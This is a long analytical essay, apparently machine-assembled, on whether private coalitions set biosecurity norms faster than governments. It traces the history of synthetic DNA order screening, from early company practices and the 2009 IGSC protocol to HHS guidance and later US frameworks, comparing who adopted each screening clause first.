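# Whether private coalitions can set norms for AI and biology faster than states

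## Who makes rules for AI and biology outside government, and what counts as setting a norm?

For about two decades, companies, nonprofits and charitable funders have been writing rules meant to keep biotechnology, and more recently artificial intelligence (AI), from helping anyone make a biological weapon. A private coalition is a group of such organizations that agree on rules but have no legal authority to impose them. It hopes to create a norm, a shared expectation of conduct, whether or not any law backs it. One argument for relying on private coalitions is that they act sooner than governments. The best-documented test of that argument is the synthetic DNA trade, where firms began checking their customers' orders in the 2000s and governments later wrote rules on the same subject.

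### How an order for DNA works

A laboratory that wants a particular gene no longer has to extract it from an organism. A researcher can copy a sequence from a database or design one on a computer, then send it to a provider (a company that makes DNA or RNA to order). She can assemble the strands she receives into genes or even whole genomes. The same process can produce dangerous viruses without a natural sample. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* (Berman, 2026) lists polio, the 1918 influenza virus and horsepox among those that scientists have already synthesized. When microbiologists first built the poliovirus genome in 2002, it cost $300,000, and the equivalent material now costs less than $1,000, according to *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a field guide from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank.

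Biosecurity specialists concentrate on DNA orders because this is the step where a digital design becomes a physical molecule, and because an order shows both who is buying and exactly what they want to make, which few other laboratory purchases do. A request for a piece of the smallpox genome, for example, reveals far more about the buyer's purpose than an order for pipettes. The field guide compared synthetic DNA with more than 200 other points at which someone might intervene, from pipettes to biosafety cabinets, and found none as promising. About 200 companies worldwide make gene-length DNA, a third of them in China, a quarter in the United States and 11% in the European Union, so a rule-maker has fairly few firms to persuade.

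People who work on DNA screening wrote that assessment, which may be a reason to discount it a little. But *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026), a review with a much wider scope, also treats synthesis as a critical control point. The more serious doubt is that people can get around this control point. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that many methods of altering DNA do not start from synthesis, as reported in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王方, 2026). A laboratory can also buy a benchtop synthesizer, which makes DNA on the premises, so no provider sees the order.

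Synthesis screening means checking an order and the customer who placed it before filling the order. Software first compares the ordered sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins, and flags a match as a sequence of concern. This is a stretch of DNA or RNA linked to a dangerous pathogen or toxin, though the exact definition has changed from one policy to the next. Flagging any match of 50 base pairs (the "letters" of DNA) catches more risks but also raises more false alarms, as Berman notes, and each alarm takes someone's time.

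Providers screen customers as well as DNA sequences. Gammack, an executive at a DNA provider, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that when an order is flagged, the company usually looks into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. Some firms go further. Elegen, another provider, states in its *Biosecurity Screening* that it verifies every customer as a legitimate researcher, whether or not an order is flagged. Free software can screen sequences, but screening customers is more expensive because it involves reading publication records, confirming affiliations and consulting sanctions lists. The Institute for Progress guide cites a study in which a human reviewer's check cost $14.04 per customer, against $1.18 with AI assistance.

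Finally, the provider keeps records that investigators can later use to trace a sequence to its buyer, including when someone has split a purchase into several orders that each looked harmless. The records do not stop a dangerous order when it arrives.

AI helps people design biological sequences, up to the complete genomes of viruses that infect bacteria. It can also produce sequences that keep a known harmful function but don't resemble any known threat. Chan and colleagues warn that software that searches for similarity may miss them.

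### The companies, the nonprofits and the people who move between them

DNA companies wrote the main private rules for their own industry. Five of them (Blue Heron Biotechnology, DNA2.0, GENEART, GenScript and Integrated DNA Technologies) founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) in 2009, according to *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022) by EBRC, an American engineering-biology consortium. Members follow the Harmonized Screening Protocol. Its first version committed them to screening the complete sequence of every synthetic gene order, according to the announcement in Bionity's *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*. The membership has since grown well beyond the founders and now includes two major Chinese providers, BGI and Tsingke Biotech.

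The nonprofits mostly build tools and bring people together. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), which works on nuclear and biological dangers, joined with the World Economic Forum to convene experts from industry, academia, government and civil society. NTI says their task was to develop the Common Mechanism, DNA screening software that any provider could use. In February 2024, NTI launched a separate body in Geneva to take over this work, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), and philanthropic donors covered its initial operating costs (NTI, 2024). IBBIS gives the software away, so it depends on gifts. A good part of the industry might come to rely on the software, but the project sought only $206,000 to $420,500 for one more year of development, according to Manifund's 2026 crowdfunding page, *Continued development of Commec, IBBIS's open-source DNA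 screening tool*.

SecureDNA, a nonprofit foundation under Swiss law based in Zug, runs a second free service and has focused on keeping orders secret, because customers often regard their sequences as trade secrets. Its system converts each piece of an order into a scrambled code and compares only the codes with its list of hazards. The sequences never leave the provider's premises, according to LCGSCO's *Safeguarding DNA Synthesis*.

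Sentinel Bio, an American nonprofit funder, has its own strategy. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026), its staff restate their goals for 2030, which include having more than 80% of the companies that sell synthetic DNA or benchtop machines screen both orders and customers. They also concede that screening gene-length orders is no longer enough by itself, because new techniques can assemble genomes from very short strands. They say they would drop interventions they have long championed if the technology made them obsolete.

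AI companies have become involved in DNA screening although they do not sell DNA. Some of them restrict what their own models will do for users who ask about dangerous biology. *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), reports that the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter in June 2026 alongside leaders of DNA companies. FAI was one of the letter's organizers. The signers asked Congress to make screening mandatory, so the letter should not count as a private group setting a rule.

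The IGSC protocol is an industry standard, although it is often grouped with other efforts under the label "nonprofit standards". The firms that wrote it also pay for the screening, lose revenue when they refuse an order, and stand to gain if their competitors have to bear the same costs. They can decline to make a sequence, while IBBIS and SecureDNA can only offer software to companies willing to run it. If the protocol spread quickly, that is evidence of what competing companies can agree on, but it is little evidence of what nonprofits can do.

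In practice, these organizations overlap. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security marks IBBIS as an IGSC member in its list of screening tools. Tessa Alexanian, who spent years building the IBBIS tool, joined Sentinel Bio in November 2026 to lead its DNA security program. Joshua Monrad, a co-founder of Sentinel Bio, also advises the OpenAI Foundation on biosecurity, according to his Institute for Progress profile. According to the think tank's field guide, fewer than 50 people worldwide work full-time on DNA synthesis security. A group that small can agree quickly, but support from several of these organizations is not the same as several independent opinions.

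### Four stages, and a different answer at each

Max Ryadnov, a chemist at Britain's National Physical Laboratory, put the case for private initiative bluntly in The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*: governments around the world are "very slow". He may well be right, but the remark leaves open what they are slow at. A norm of this kind passes through four stages:

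1. **Proposal.** Someone publishes a rule specific enough for a company to follow.
2. **Adoption.** Most of the relevant firms follow it.
3. **Codification.** A government writes the practice into a document of its own, which may be anything from voluntary advice to a law.
4. **Enforcement.** Someone checks whether firms comply, and makes it costly for them not to.

Different actors can lead at different stages of setting a norm. In *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026) credit private entities with the first steps to prevent misuse, but describe what followed as a series of reactions by both the federal government and private entities. A coalition might publish a rule a year before any ministry does and still be unable to enforce it on outsiders fifteen years later, so private groups could be faster at proposing rules without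 being faster at enforcing them.

Adoption is the hardest of the four to assign a date to, because the date depends on whether one counts companies or the DNA they sell. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) reports that by 2024 the major providers commonly screened their orders, while smaller ones still did so inconsistently. If the large firms fill most orders, most of the DNA sold could be screened well before most companies adopt the norm.

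There is also disagreement about how much adoption is enough. Berman sees a weakest-link problem, in which everyone's security depends on the least regulated jurisdiction. On that view, even very high adoption leaves most of the danger in place, because a buyer refused by one company can go to another. The Institute for Progress guide rejects this view. It models an attacker who may be deterred before ordering, may reach a provider that screens or one that does not, and may try again after a refusal. In the model, raising coverage from 10% to 20% changed almost nothing, but the benefits rose quickly once coverage passed 50–60%. The guide sets a target of 80%.

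Their reasoning is that an attacker who cannot tell which providers screen has to treat every order as a risk. They compare screening with LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter for tracking stolen cars. Theft fell sharply in American cities that introduced it, although fewer than 2% of cars carried one. The argument is plausible, but it works only while outsiders cannot easily identify the firms that do not screen. That secrecy conflicts with the way norms usually spread among companies, which is that firms see one another complying and customers can reward them for it. The thresholds also come from a model and cannot be checked against actual attacks, since the same writers note that there is no known case of anyone using synthetic DNA to build a bioweapon. The thresholds therefore support little more than treating a bare majority of firms as a weak form of adoption.

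### From guidance to statute

Codified norms vary widely in force, with voluntary guidance at the weak end. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued its first screening recommendations in *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers of Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA* (2010). HHS stated that following them was voluntary, but reminded providers of their duties under existing regulations. Guidance can still carry some indirect legal weight. Berman points out that if a provider's DNA were used in an attack and victims sued, compliance with the guidance would arguably help show that the company had taken reasonable care. But Berman doubts that such lawsuits would get far, because a claimant would have to trace the DNA to its maker and persuade a court to hold that company responsible for someone else's crime.

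A funding condition is stronger, though it binds only those who accept government research money. In 2024, the White House told recipients of federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA only from providers that followed its screening framework. The legal duty fell on buyers, but it also put pressure on sellers, including abroad. The Institute for Progress spoke to a German provider that adopted a premium screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for US federal grants. To show compliance, a provider attested that it followed the framework, either on a public website or in a statement to the customer and the funding agency, according to Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) advice to companies. This self-attestation involved no outside check.

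A statute that binds a whole market is among the strongest kinds of norm. Neither the United States nor the European Union has yet passed one for DNA screening. A US Senate bill from January 2026 would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require screening by gene synthesis providers, whoever their customers are, according to a summary by lawyers on Mondaq, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. The European Commission's proposed Biotech Act would cover sellers outside the EU that supply customers inside it. Mehta and Hopkins put its maximum penalty at 5% of a company's annual global revenue.

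A rule can bind some people strongly without covering everyone. The national DNA screening policy that the White House issued in November 2026 is still a funding condition and still doesn't cover privately funded buyers. Yet a violator can lose its funding at once and become ineligible for federal money for up to five years, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*. That makes the policy about as binding as a law for a university laboratory, though it doesn't apply to a start-up that lives on venture capital. Berman classifies funding and procurement conditions as "hard law", along with statutes and treaties. This fairly reflects their force over those who take the money but tends to obscure how many people they don't cover.

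The scale also affects how to compare speed fairly. Anyone, including a government, can write a non-binding rule fairly quickly, while a statute takes longer no matter who wants it. The gap between the companies' 2009 protocol and a law that Congress has still not passed is therefore partly a difference between voluntary rules and statutes. A private protocol is more comparable to a government's voluntary guidance, since neither can compel a company to screen.

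## Did companies agree on DNA screening before governments did?

The companies in the IGSC announced their screening protocol on 19 November 2009, and the US government published draft voluntary guidance through HHS eight days later. Later accounts still describe industry as leading. The Scientist places the government "one step behind industry", and Berman writes that the main screening standards came from private industry rather than from governments or international organizations. An eight-day gap is too short to support this claim by itself, so the claim depends on what each side did in the previous eight years.

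### Companies begin screening on their own

Blue Heron Biotechnology, a gene maker in Bothell, Washington, at first checked only its customers' credentials. After the September 2001 attacks and the anthrax letters that followed, it began to check the DNA as well, according to *Double-Edged DNA*, a 2010 history in Issues in Science and Technology. It agreed to test Blackwatch, a program from Craic Computing in Seattle that compared each order with a database of DNA from known pathogens. An employee then reviewed any close match and the customer behind it. Epstein and colleagues point out that the company did not have to send the order to an outside database, so customers' designs stayed confidential.

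By 2010, Blue Heron had found many pathogen sequences in its orders but no customer with malicious intent. Nearly all of these orders were for vaccine development or basic research. In July 2009, for example, a Japanese government laboratory ordered 30% of the genome of Lujo virus, a hemorrhagic fever virus discovered in Zambia the year before. Blue Heron reviewed the order, decided it was legitimate and filled it.

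The exact start of this screening is unclear because neither history gives a month, and they give different years for the company's founding (1999 and 2001). By the mid-2000s, many suppliers in the United States and Europe screened their orders, but their methods varied and a few firms refused to screen. Representatives of Integrated DNA Technologies noted that the industry had no standard way to check customers and that, apart from export controls, no government rule specified how to do it.

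In 2004, shortly after an early conference on synthetic biology, the Harvard biologist George Church circulated one of the first proposals for a common screening rule. His plan was to check every DNA order against the select agents, the pathogens and toxins that US law restricts as severe threats. A clearinghouse would investigate matches, look for related orders at other vendors and alert law enforcement if an order seemed suspicious. Church also wanted licenses for synthesis machines and reagents. A government would presumably have had to issue those, so his private proposal was partly a request for regulation.

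Congress acted in the same year, but on a much narrower matter. A statute of 17 December 2004 made it a crime to acquire, engineer or synthesize the smallpox virus without authorization, with fines of up to $2 million and prison terms from 25 years to life. It did not require anyone to screen orders, but it covered any virus with at least 85% of the smallpox gene sequence, which arguably included vaccinia, the virus in the smallpox vaccine. DNA companies worried that they might unknowingly help someone commit a serious felony by filling an ordinary order. The law therefore gave gene makers a reason to know what they were selling nearly five years before the industry finished its own code.

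At a conference in Berkeley in May 2006, some researchers and company representatives proposed that firms screen orders and report suspicious ones to law enforcement, but the meeting as a whole never voted on the idea. Public pressure followed in June, when the Guardian reported that one of its journalists had bought a short fragment of smallpox DNA by mail order under an invented company name. The story led to calls for stricter regulation. Epstein and colleagues think companies probably also took it as a warning that the whole industry would suffer if anyone used mail-order DNA to cause harm.

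That summer, seven companies formed the International Consortium for Polynucleotide Synthesis: Blue Heron, GENEART, Codon Devices, Coda Genomics, BaseClear, Bioneer and Integrated DNA Technologies. They wanted to harmonize their biosecurity practices and head off more laws like the smallpox statute. They worked with the FBI on a pilot project, the Synthetic Biology Tripwire Initiative, and by October 2007 companies had a channel for reporting suspicious orders to the bureau. Neither history reports that the consortium produced a common screening standard. It relied on volunteers and gradually became inactive.

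### Washington hears the case for mandatory screening and chooses guidance

While the seven companies were getting organized, a federal advisory board was already considering stronger measures. The government had set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) in 2004 to advise it on research that could be misused. On 25 October 2006, the board unanimously supported a report on the synthesis of select agents (NSABB, 2006), which it released that December. The report recommended that the government develop and mandate common standards for screening orders, checking customers and keeping records. It also recommended tying federal research funding to the use of compliant vendors, and repealing the smallpox provision because its definition was too broad.

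The funding condition that the White House adopted in 2024 was therefore already in a government advisory report in 2006, before the industry had a draft code. But the board was only advising, and it acknowledged that scientists did not agree on how to define the sequences that belonged to a select agent, or on the best way to screen for them. Without that agreement, a screening requirement is not yet a rule that a company can follow, so the report falls a little short of the proposal stage.

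In June 2007, the White House convened a group of federal agencies to respond, and the group chose voluntary guidelines. Officials worried that binding rules would hinder legitimate research and put American suppliers at a disadvantage against foreign competitors. They also expected the technology to keep changing, and guidelines are easier to revise than regulations. They planned to test the guidelines for a few years. Tucker (2009), in *Screening Framework Guidance for Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA Providers*, a slide presentation by an HHS staff member, summed up the case for a voluntary approach as "Greater efficacy and reduced negative economic impact". Companies can ignore voluntary guidelines, so the claim of greater efficacy makes more sense if officials thought a binding American rule would send customers to suppliers abroad.

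The government took 29 months, from June 2007 to November 2009, to publish a first draft of voluntary guidance. Slow legislation did not cause the delay, because the government had already decided against a law.

In October 2007, a nongovernmental team from the J. Craig Venter Institute, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the Center for Strategic and International Studies published *Synthetic Genomics: Options for Governance*. It set out policy options for DNA suppliers, owners of benchtop synthesizers, and users and their institutions. One would have required companies to screen orders with approved software. Another would have required an official at each institution to verify that the buyer was a legitimate user. The team did not recommend any of the options.

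Gerald Epstein co-wrote the 2007 report and is the lead author of the 2026 history, so the history is partly a participant's account. The history describes wide support since 2007 for the report's options, especially compulsory screening by companies. But the report doesn't show that private groups led the way, because the advisory board had endorsed mandatory screening ten months earlier.

### The standards war of 2009

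Five German companies outside the earlier consortium had already founded a second industry group, the International Association Synthetic Biology (IASB), in April 2007. A year later they held a workshop in Munich, where the members agreed that they should not compete on biosecurity. By mid-2008 they were circulating a draft code of conduct for comment.

Under the German code, software would compare each order with GenBank, the US National Institutes of Health's public database of DNA sequences. A human expert would then decide which known sequence was the closest match. If that match was worrying, the company would investigate the customer before filling the order. Many suppliers already worked roughly this way, but experts were expensive, and the falling price of synthetic DNA left companies with less money to pay them.

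In August 2009, two of the largest suppliers, DNA2.0 of California and GENEART of Germany, proposed a cheaper alternative in which software would check orders against a frequently updated list of dangerous sequences, without a human expert. Nature's *Keeping Genes Out Of Terrorists' Hands* (2009) described the dispute as a brewing "standards war". Stephen Maurer, a lawyer at the University of California, Berkeley, called it "a race to the bottom" in a passage that the Lifeboat Foundation reposted. Maurer studied the industry but was not a neutral observer, because he had also helped write the German code.

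His objection still had merit, because a list catches only what its compilers put on it, while an expert can investigate an unfamiliar match. Critics complained that the automated plan would be less effective than the methods many companies were already using. By September, the plan's supporters had backed down.

The industry remained divided. DNA2.0 and GENEART held secret meetings with other large suppliers while the IASB finished its code at a workshop in Cambridge, Massachusetts, on 3 November. All five IASB members promised to adopt the code, and Generay Biotech of Shanghai soon became the first outside company to do so. GENEART and Blue Heron held off, although *Gene-makers put forward security standards* reports that both said their practices differed little from the code. According to Issues in Science and Technology, they objected that it left key technical decisions to an expert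 group that would not answer directly to the companies. John Mulligan of Blue Heron predicted that rival documents would not matter much, because "it's going to come to the same thing".

He was largely right. Sixteen days later, Blue Heron, GENEART, DNA2.0 and the two other founders announced the IGSC. (European Biotechnology Science and Industry News' *Gene synthesis companies establish measures to counter bioterrorism* (2009), published on 20 November, dates the announcement to the day before.) Their protocol had five parts:

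- screening of every ordered sequence
- screening of customers
- record keeping for at least eight years
- refusal and reporting of problematic orders
- compliance with existing law

It also required a human expert to review any match with a pathogen or toxin. DNA2.0 and GENEART agreed to this review, which they had tried to remove three months earlier.

The agreement was less complete than the announcement suggested. The members were still building their shared database of regulated pathogens, so each company used its own in the meantime. Accounts also differ on how strict the protocol was. Issues in Science and Technology reports that companies had to reject any order encoding an infectious virus or a working toxin on the select agent list. The IGSC's own founding announcement is softer and says the companies reserve the right to refuse an order.

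The cheaper plan failed and the two surviving standards were nearly identical in substance, so competition between private standards did not weaken the screening method. It did not clearly improve the method either, since the German code mostly consisted of practices that many firms already followed.

Issues in Science and Technology gives an economic reason why a race to the bottom was unlikely. Screening costs little compared with the rest of the business, so a company gains hardly any price advantage by skipping it, and illicit orders are too few to keep a rogue supplier in business. Big customers can also insist on screening, as the drug company AstraZeneca already did. Epstein and colleagues, however, describe expert review as a growing burden as DNA became cheaper. If they are right, companies would have been more tempted to cut corners after 2009. Conditions in 2009 also worked against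 a race to the bottom, because the automated plan was visibly worse than existing practice and a leading scientific journal was covering the dispute. A dispute in a newer industry, with no established practice to defend, could easily end differently.

Competition more clearly affected who controlled the standard. The IASB had let any interested firm help draft its code. The IGSC's founders wrote theirs in private, and only members would have a say in later changes, which worried smaller companies.

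The German group had also planned to certify suppliers every year and award them a seal of approval, and it was considering sending them fake orders to test their screening. None of the IGSC's five parts included an outside check of this kind. The largest companies, which claimed about 80% of world capacity, had backed a standard with similar screening rules and weaker plans for verification. So something like the "race to the bottom" may have happened in the checks on companies, though not in the screening method.

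### Who was following whom?

HHS's draft *Screening Framework Guidance for Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA Providers* (27 November 2009) recommended checking customers and screening double-stranded DNA at least 200 base pairs long. Its Best Match method flagged a sequence only if it was more closely related to a select agent than to anything else in GenBank.

At a workshop in Washington in January 2010, critics argued that Best Match was weaker than either industry standard because it missed dangerous organisms that were not on the list, such as the SARS virus. One participant warned that if the government endorsed Best Match, companies that favored fast, cheap screening would embrace it and their competitors would have to follow. A government document might then start the competitive lowering of standards that the companies had just avoided.

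Epstein and colleagues consider the HHS draft and the IGSC protocol more evenly matched. They say the draft gave more detail than the protocol on warning signs in a customer's behavior and allowed companies to screen for organisms outside the official lists. The IGSC announced in January 2010 that the draft was largely consistent with its own protocol.

The dates on each side look like this:

| Step | Companies and researchers | US government |
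| --- | --- | --- |
| Screening of orders begins | Blue Heron, after the 2001 attacks | No equivalent |
| Early call for common rules | George Church's proposal, 2004 | Advisory board report, December 2006 |
| Organized effort begins | Seven-company consortium, summer 2006 | Interagency group, June 2007 |
| Draft text | IASB code, mid-2008 | HHS draft guidance, 27 November 2009 |
| Final text | IASB code, 3 November 2009; IGSC protocol, 19 November 2009 | HHS guidance, October 2010 |

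The often-cited eight-day gap runs from the companies' final protocol to the government's draft, so it understates the companies' lead. They were more than a year ahead in producing a draft and about eleven months ahead in producing a final text.

But the companies had also started earlier. About 40 months passed between the founding of the seven-company consortium and the IGSC protocol, roughly the same as between the first meeting of the interagency group and the HHS final guidance. The match is partly luck, since the two industry consortia were separate organizations with only three founding companies in common. Still, there is little evidence here that the large companies worked faster than the federal government. The German association was faster, taking 19 months from its first workshop to its final code, but it needed the agreement of only five firms, and most of the market stayed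 outside.

Neither the IGSC nor the government could have copied the other's final product in November 2009. The IGSC announced its protocol the week before the government's draft came out, which was too late to have prompted a draft that several federal agencies had to agree on. Tucker's slides also list the government's approval of its screening framework as a separate milestone, before the draft's release.

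According to Issues in Science and Technology, companies and the US government did not formally coordinate their screening guidelines, but they talked enough to keep them largely compatible. Officials attended the Cambridge workshop, where Robert Mikulak of the State Department said that the government would release its own draft guidelines by the end of the year and that the German code was similar to them. In the IGSC's founding announcement, a lawyer for Integrated DNA Technologies described more than three years of close consultation with the FBI and the Departments of Homeland Security and State. HHS wrote its draft so that companies could easily fit it into their existing protocols.

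The dates are consistent with the IGSC having hurried to publish before the government did, but these accounts contain no report of that, and the large companies had already been meeting privately for some weeks before Mikulak spoke.

The companies announced the first version of their Harmonized Screening Protocol almost eleven months before HHS issued its final guidance in 2010. In its 2024 protocol, quoted by Epstein and colleagues, the IGSC says it responded to that guidance "by publishing the first version of its Harmonized Screening Protocol", which cannot be right as it stands.

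Epstein and colleagues insert "[v2]" into the quotation, apparently to suggest that the IGSC meant its second version. That reading is plausible, since the IGSC presents the 2017 version as a way to help companies comply with the HHS guidance. The IGSC may also have announced its protocol in 2009 without publishing a full text until later. The abstract of the same history also reverses the order, describing the industry as turning government guidance into standards, but the body of the article dates the protocol to 2009.

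In *Prudence and policy*, Terrill and Peek gave companies more credit, arguing that DNA producers had "taken the lead" on screening. Damon Terrill was also the Integrated DNA Technologies lawyer who described the years of consultation with federal agencies. A company might want credit for leadership when it is arguing for self-regulation, and might prefer to look obedient once official guidance exists. The dates are a better guide to what happened than either description, neither of which is strong evidence.

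Private companies did lead, but only to a limited extent. Individual companies were screening DNA orders about eight years before HHS offered any advice, and the industry finished its common standards about a year before the government finished its guidance. But industry and government drafted these largely in parallel and were in regular contact, and a government board was the first to put mandatory standards and a funding condition on the official agenda. Companies that acted alone, such as Blue Heron, had the longest lead. When the large suppliers had to agree with one another, they took about as long as the federal agencies.

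## How long did governments take to adopt the private standards?

HHS took less than a year to write most of the companies' 2009 rules into its own voluntary guidance. The federal government then took another thirteen and a half years, until April 2024, to make any research funding conditional on the rules. An average of the two periods would mean little, because the companies wrote some clauses first, the government wrote others first, and for much of the time neither was writing any.

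### What HHS took over in 2010

HHS acknowledged that it borrowed from the private standards. Its final guidance, effective on 13 October 2010, says that officials developed it "in light of providers' existing protocols".

The clearest case is the rule on which orders to screen. HHS's November 2009 draft covered only orders of 200 base pairs or more, while the IGSC had just promised to screen every gene order. HHS received 22 responses. Some commenters wanted to raise the minimum to 1,000 base pairs because they thought 200 was impractical. More wanted no minimum, since most providers already screened everything. HHS agreed with the second group, conceded that the minimum had no scientific justification, and dropped it.

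The final text kept the number 200 for a different purpose. It asked providers to screen every order of double-stranded DNA, but they only had to catch dangerous stretches at least 200 base pairs long. Specialists call this minimum length the screening window, and ten years later it became one of the main things people wanted to change.

HHS also removed unusually large or repeated orders from the draft's warning signs after customers and providers explained that such orders were normal. It extended the guidance from commercial sellers to everyone who supplies synthetic DNA.

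Some commenters wanted HHS to adopt a more demanding method, closer to the industry's own codes, in which a person would examine every database match above a certain level of similarity. HHS kept its Best Match method because it saw no clear criteria for deciding which matches beyond the closest one should count. Companies remained free to do more. Epstein and colleagues report that some people in the industry thought the guidance set a lower standard than the one they already followed. HHS could probably move quickly in 2010 partly because it wrote down what the companies agreed on and left the hardest technical question to them.

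### Who wrote each clause first

The table compares the final texts on each side. Most of the dates come from Epstein and colleagues, the window in the IGSC's latest protocol comes from Berman, and the framework's deadlines come from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Frequently Asked Questions*. A nucleotide is a single "letter" of DNA or RNA, so 50 nucleotides correspond to 50 base pairs of double-stranded DNA.

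| Clause | IGSC protocol | HHS guidance | Who was first | 2024 framework |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Screening of every gene order | November 2009 | October 2010 | Companies, by about 11 months | Yes, from 200 nucleotides up |
| Checks on customers | November 2009 | October 2010 | Companies, by about 11 months | Yes |
| Record-keeping | 8 years (November 2009) | 8 years (October 2010), then 3 (October 2023) | Companies, by about 11 months | 3 years |
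| "Bona fide" users | November 2017 at the latest | October 2023 | Companies, by almost 6 years or more | Legitimacy check for sequences of concern |
| Pools of short strands | May 2020, as a recommendation | October 2023 | Companies, by 3 years and 5 months | From October 2026 |
| Sequences beyond the official lists | Still under discussion in September 2024 | October 2023 | Government | "Efforts" from October 2026 |
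| 50-nucleotide window | September 2024, to start by 2026 | October 2023, to start within 3 years | Government, by about 11 months | From October 2026 |
| Funding condition | None | None | Government, in an advisory report of December 2006 | Yes, 17 years and 4 months after that report |

The companies' lead on the basic rules was therefore short, and most of the long intervals need some qualification.

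The IGSC and HHS both chose eight years as the period for keeping records, but HHS did not necessarily copy the IGSC. The HHS guidance ties the figure to the statute of limitations for possessing a biological agent without a reasonable justification, and a lawyer at a DNA company could have found the same statute. In 2023 HHS reduced the minimum to three years, while still preferring eight where possible, and the framework kept the three-year minimum. The IGSC stayed at eight, and the national policy of November 2026 returned to eight.

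IGSC members promise to supply genes from regulated pathogens only to "bona fide" government laboratories, universities, nonprofit institutes and industrial laboratories that do legitimate research. Epstein and colleagues date this wording to version 2 of the protocol, in 2017, and find the term again six years later in the HHS guidance of 2023. *Next Steps for Access to Safe, Secure DNA Synthesis* (Diggans and Leproust, 2019) describes the 2017 revision as minor edits plus a promise not to make any sequence whose best match is the smallpox virus. Diggans and Leproust both worked at Twist Bioscience, a DNA provider and an officer of the IGSC. If their description is right, the "bona fide" wording was already in the original protocol, and the industry led by more than six years.

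But the phrase was in federal law before the industry used it. ASPR's *Reference Material and Related Resources*, a web page of the HHS preparedness office, quotes a criminal statute that exempted "bona fide research", and HHS cited the same statute in its 2010 guidance. HHS also told companies in that guidance to verify that anyone ordering a flagged sequence was a legitimate user. The six-year lag may therefore reflect a delay in adopting the wording more than the practice.

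HHS moved beyond the official pathogen lists before the IGSC did, but it took more than a decade. In 2010 it limited sequences of concern to those from select agents and, for foreign orders, pathogens that need an export license. It declined to go further because, it said, nobody yet knew enough about what makes a sequence dangerous to write clear criteria, though it invited companies to build wider databases. The IGSC's first protocol covered only agents that the United States or the European Union regulated, and the 2017 version drew on more national lists, but these were still lists of regulated pathogens. In its April 2022 draft, HHS included any sequence that contributes to toxicity or pathogenicity, even if the organism it came from was unregulated. According to Berman, the IGSC acknowledges the issue in its 2024 protocol and promises to adapt as the field develops.

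Here too, some companies acting alone moved well before the group they belonged to, and before governments. HHS noted in 2010 that many providers had already taken measures against threats outside the lists.

The shorter window began with comments from outside government. When HHS asked in 2020 how to revise its guidance, most respondents wanted a window shorter than 200 base pairs so that screening would find dangerous sequences embedded in longer orders, according to a summary by ASPR. Epstein and colleagues report broad support for 40 to 50. HHS proposed 50 in April 2022 and confirmed it in October 2023. The IGSC still used 200 at that point, and it kept that figure in its September 2024 protocol while planning to move to 50 by 2026. Companies may well have been among those who asked HHS for the change, but their consortium added it to its own rules only after HHS had.

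For oligonucleotides, the short strands that a laboratory can join into genes, the private standard came first. HHS left them out of its 2010 guidance because assembling a pathogen from them was harder than starting from gene-length DNA, and because screening them would have placed a heavy burden on their makers. By 2019 companies could sell very large mixed pools of short strands, and Diggans and Leproust warned that a modestly equipped laboratory could assemble a controlled gene from one. Because screening each strand separately would raise too many false alarms, they proposed that software work out which longer sequences a customer could build from the pool and screen those. About a year later, version 2.1 of the IGSC protocol recommended screening oligonucleotide pools. HHS extended its guidance to single-stranded DNA and RNA in 2023, and told providers to consider whether a customer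 could combine several short orders.

### The companies' protocol stood still too

The IGSC published version 2 of its protocol on 19 November 2017, eight years to the day after announcing the first. Epstein and colleagues treat it as a real modernization. By then the members' shared database of regulated pathogens was in use, the protocol required annual updates to it, and companies had more freedom to use methods other than Best Match. But Diggans and Leproust, who had inside knowledge of the consortium, saw little change in version 2.

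Limited resources help explain the slow pace. Wheeler, Carter and colleagues (2024) point out in *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* that the IGSC has no full-time employees and no funding to maintain its database. Its members also had less reason to hurry, because their protocol already went beyond the official guidance in some respects. Still, the eight-year gap between versions is hard to reconcile with the idea that private rules keep up with technology while government rules lag behind. HHS was slower still, taking thirteen years to revise its guidance.

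In 2024 the consortium was openly following the government. It published version 3.0 of its screening protocol on 3 September, about four months after the White House released its framework. The IGSC said it wanted to provide "specificity and context" for screening and to align with the 2023 HHS guidance, the president's order on AI and the framework. The protocol remained stricter in places. Members must keep every screening result for at least eight years, and they may sell DNA from regulated pathogens to a reseller only if the reseller identifies the end users and demonstrates their compliance.

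Official documents had been shaping company practice for some time. *Screening State of Play* (Kane and Parker, 2024), which drew on 18 interviews with DNA providers and others in the field, found that companies had generally built their procedures on some combination of the 2010 HHS guidance and the American, European and international control lists. A provider that started screening in 2015 could take its rules from HHS without having joined the IGSC, so it is difficult to say whose norm it had adopted.

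### Thirteen years to revise, about three of them spent drafting

HHS promised in 2010 to review its guidance regularly. Officials held some meetings, including one with the J. Craig Venter Institute about a report it published in 2015, but Epstein and colleagues found no concerted effort until 2018. That January, Canadian researchers published a method for building horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from synthetic DNA. Many scientists had considered this infeasible because the genome is so large. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) began a review, HHS convened several meetings, and then the work lapsed.

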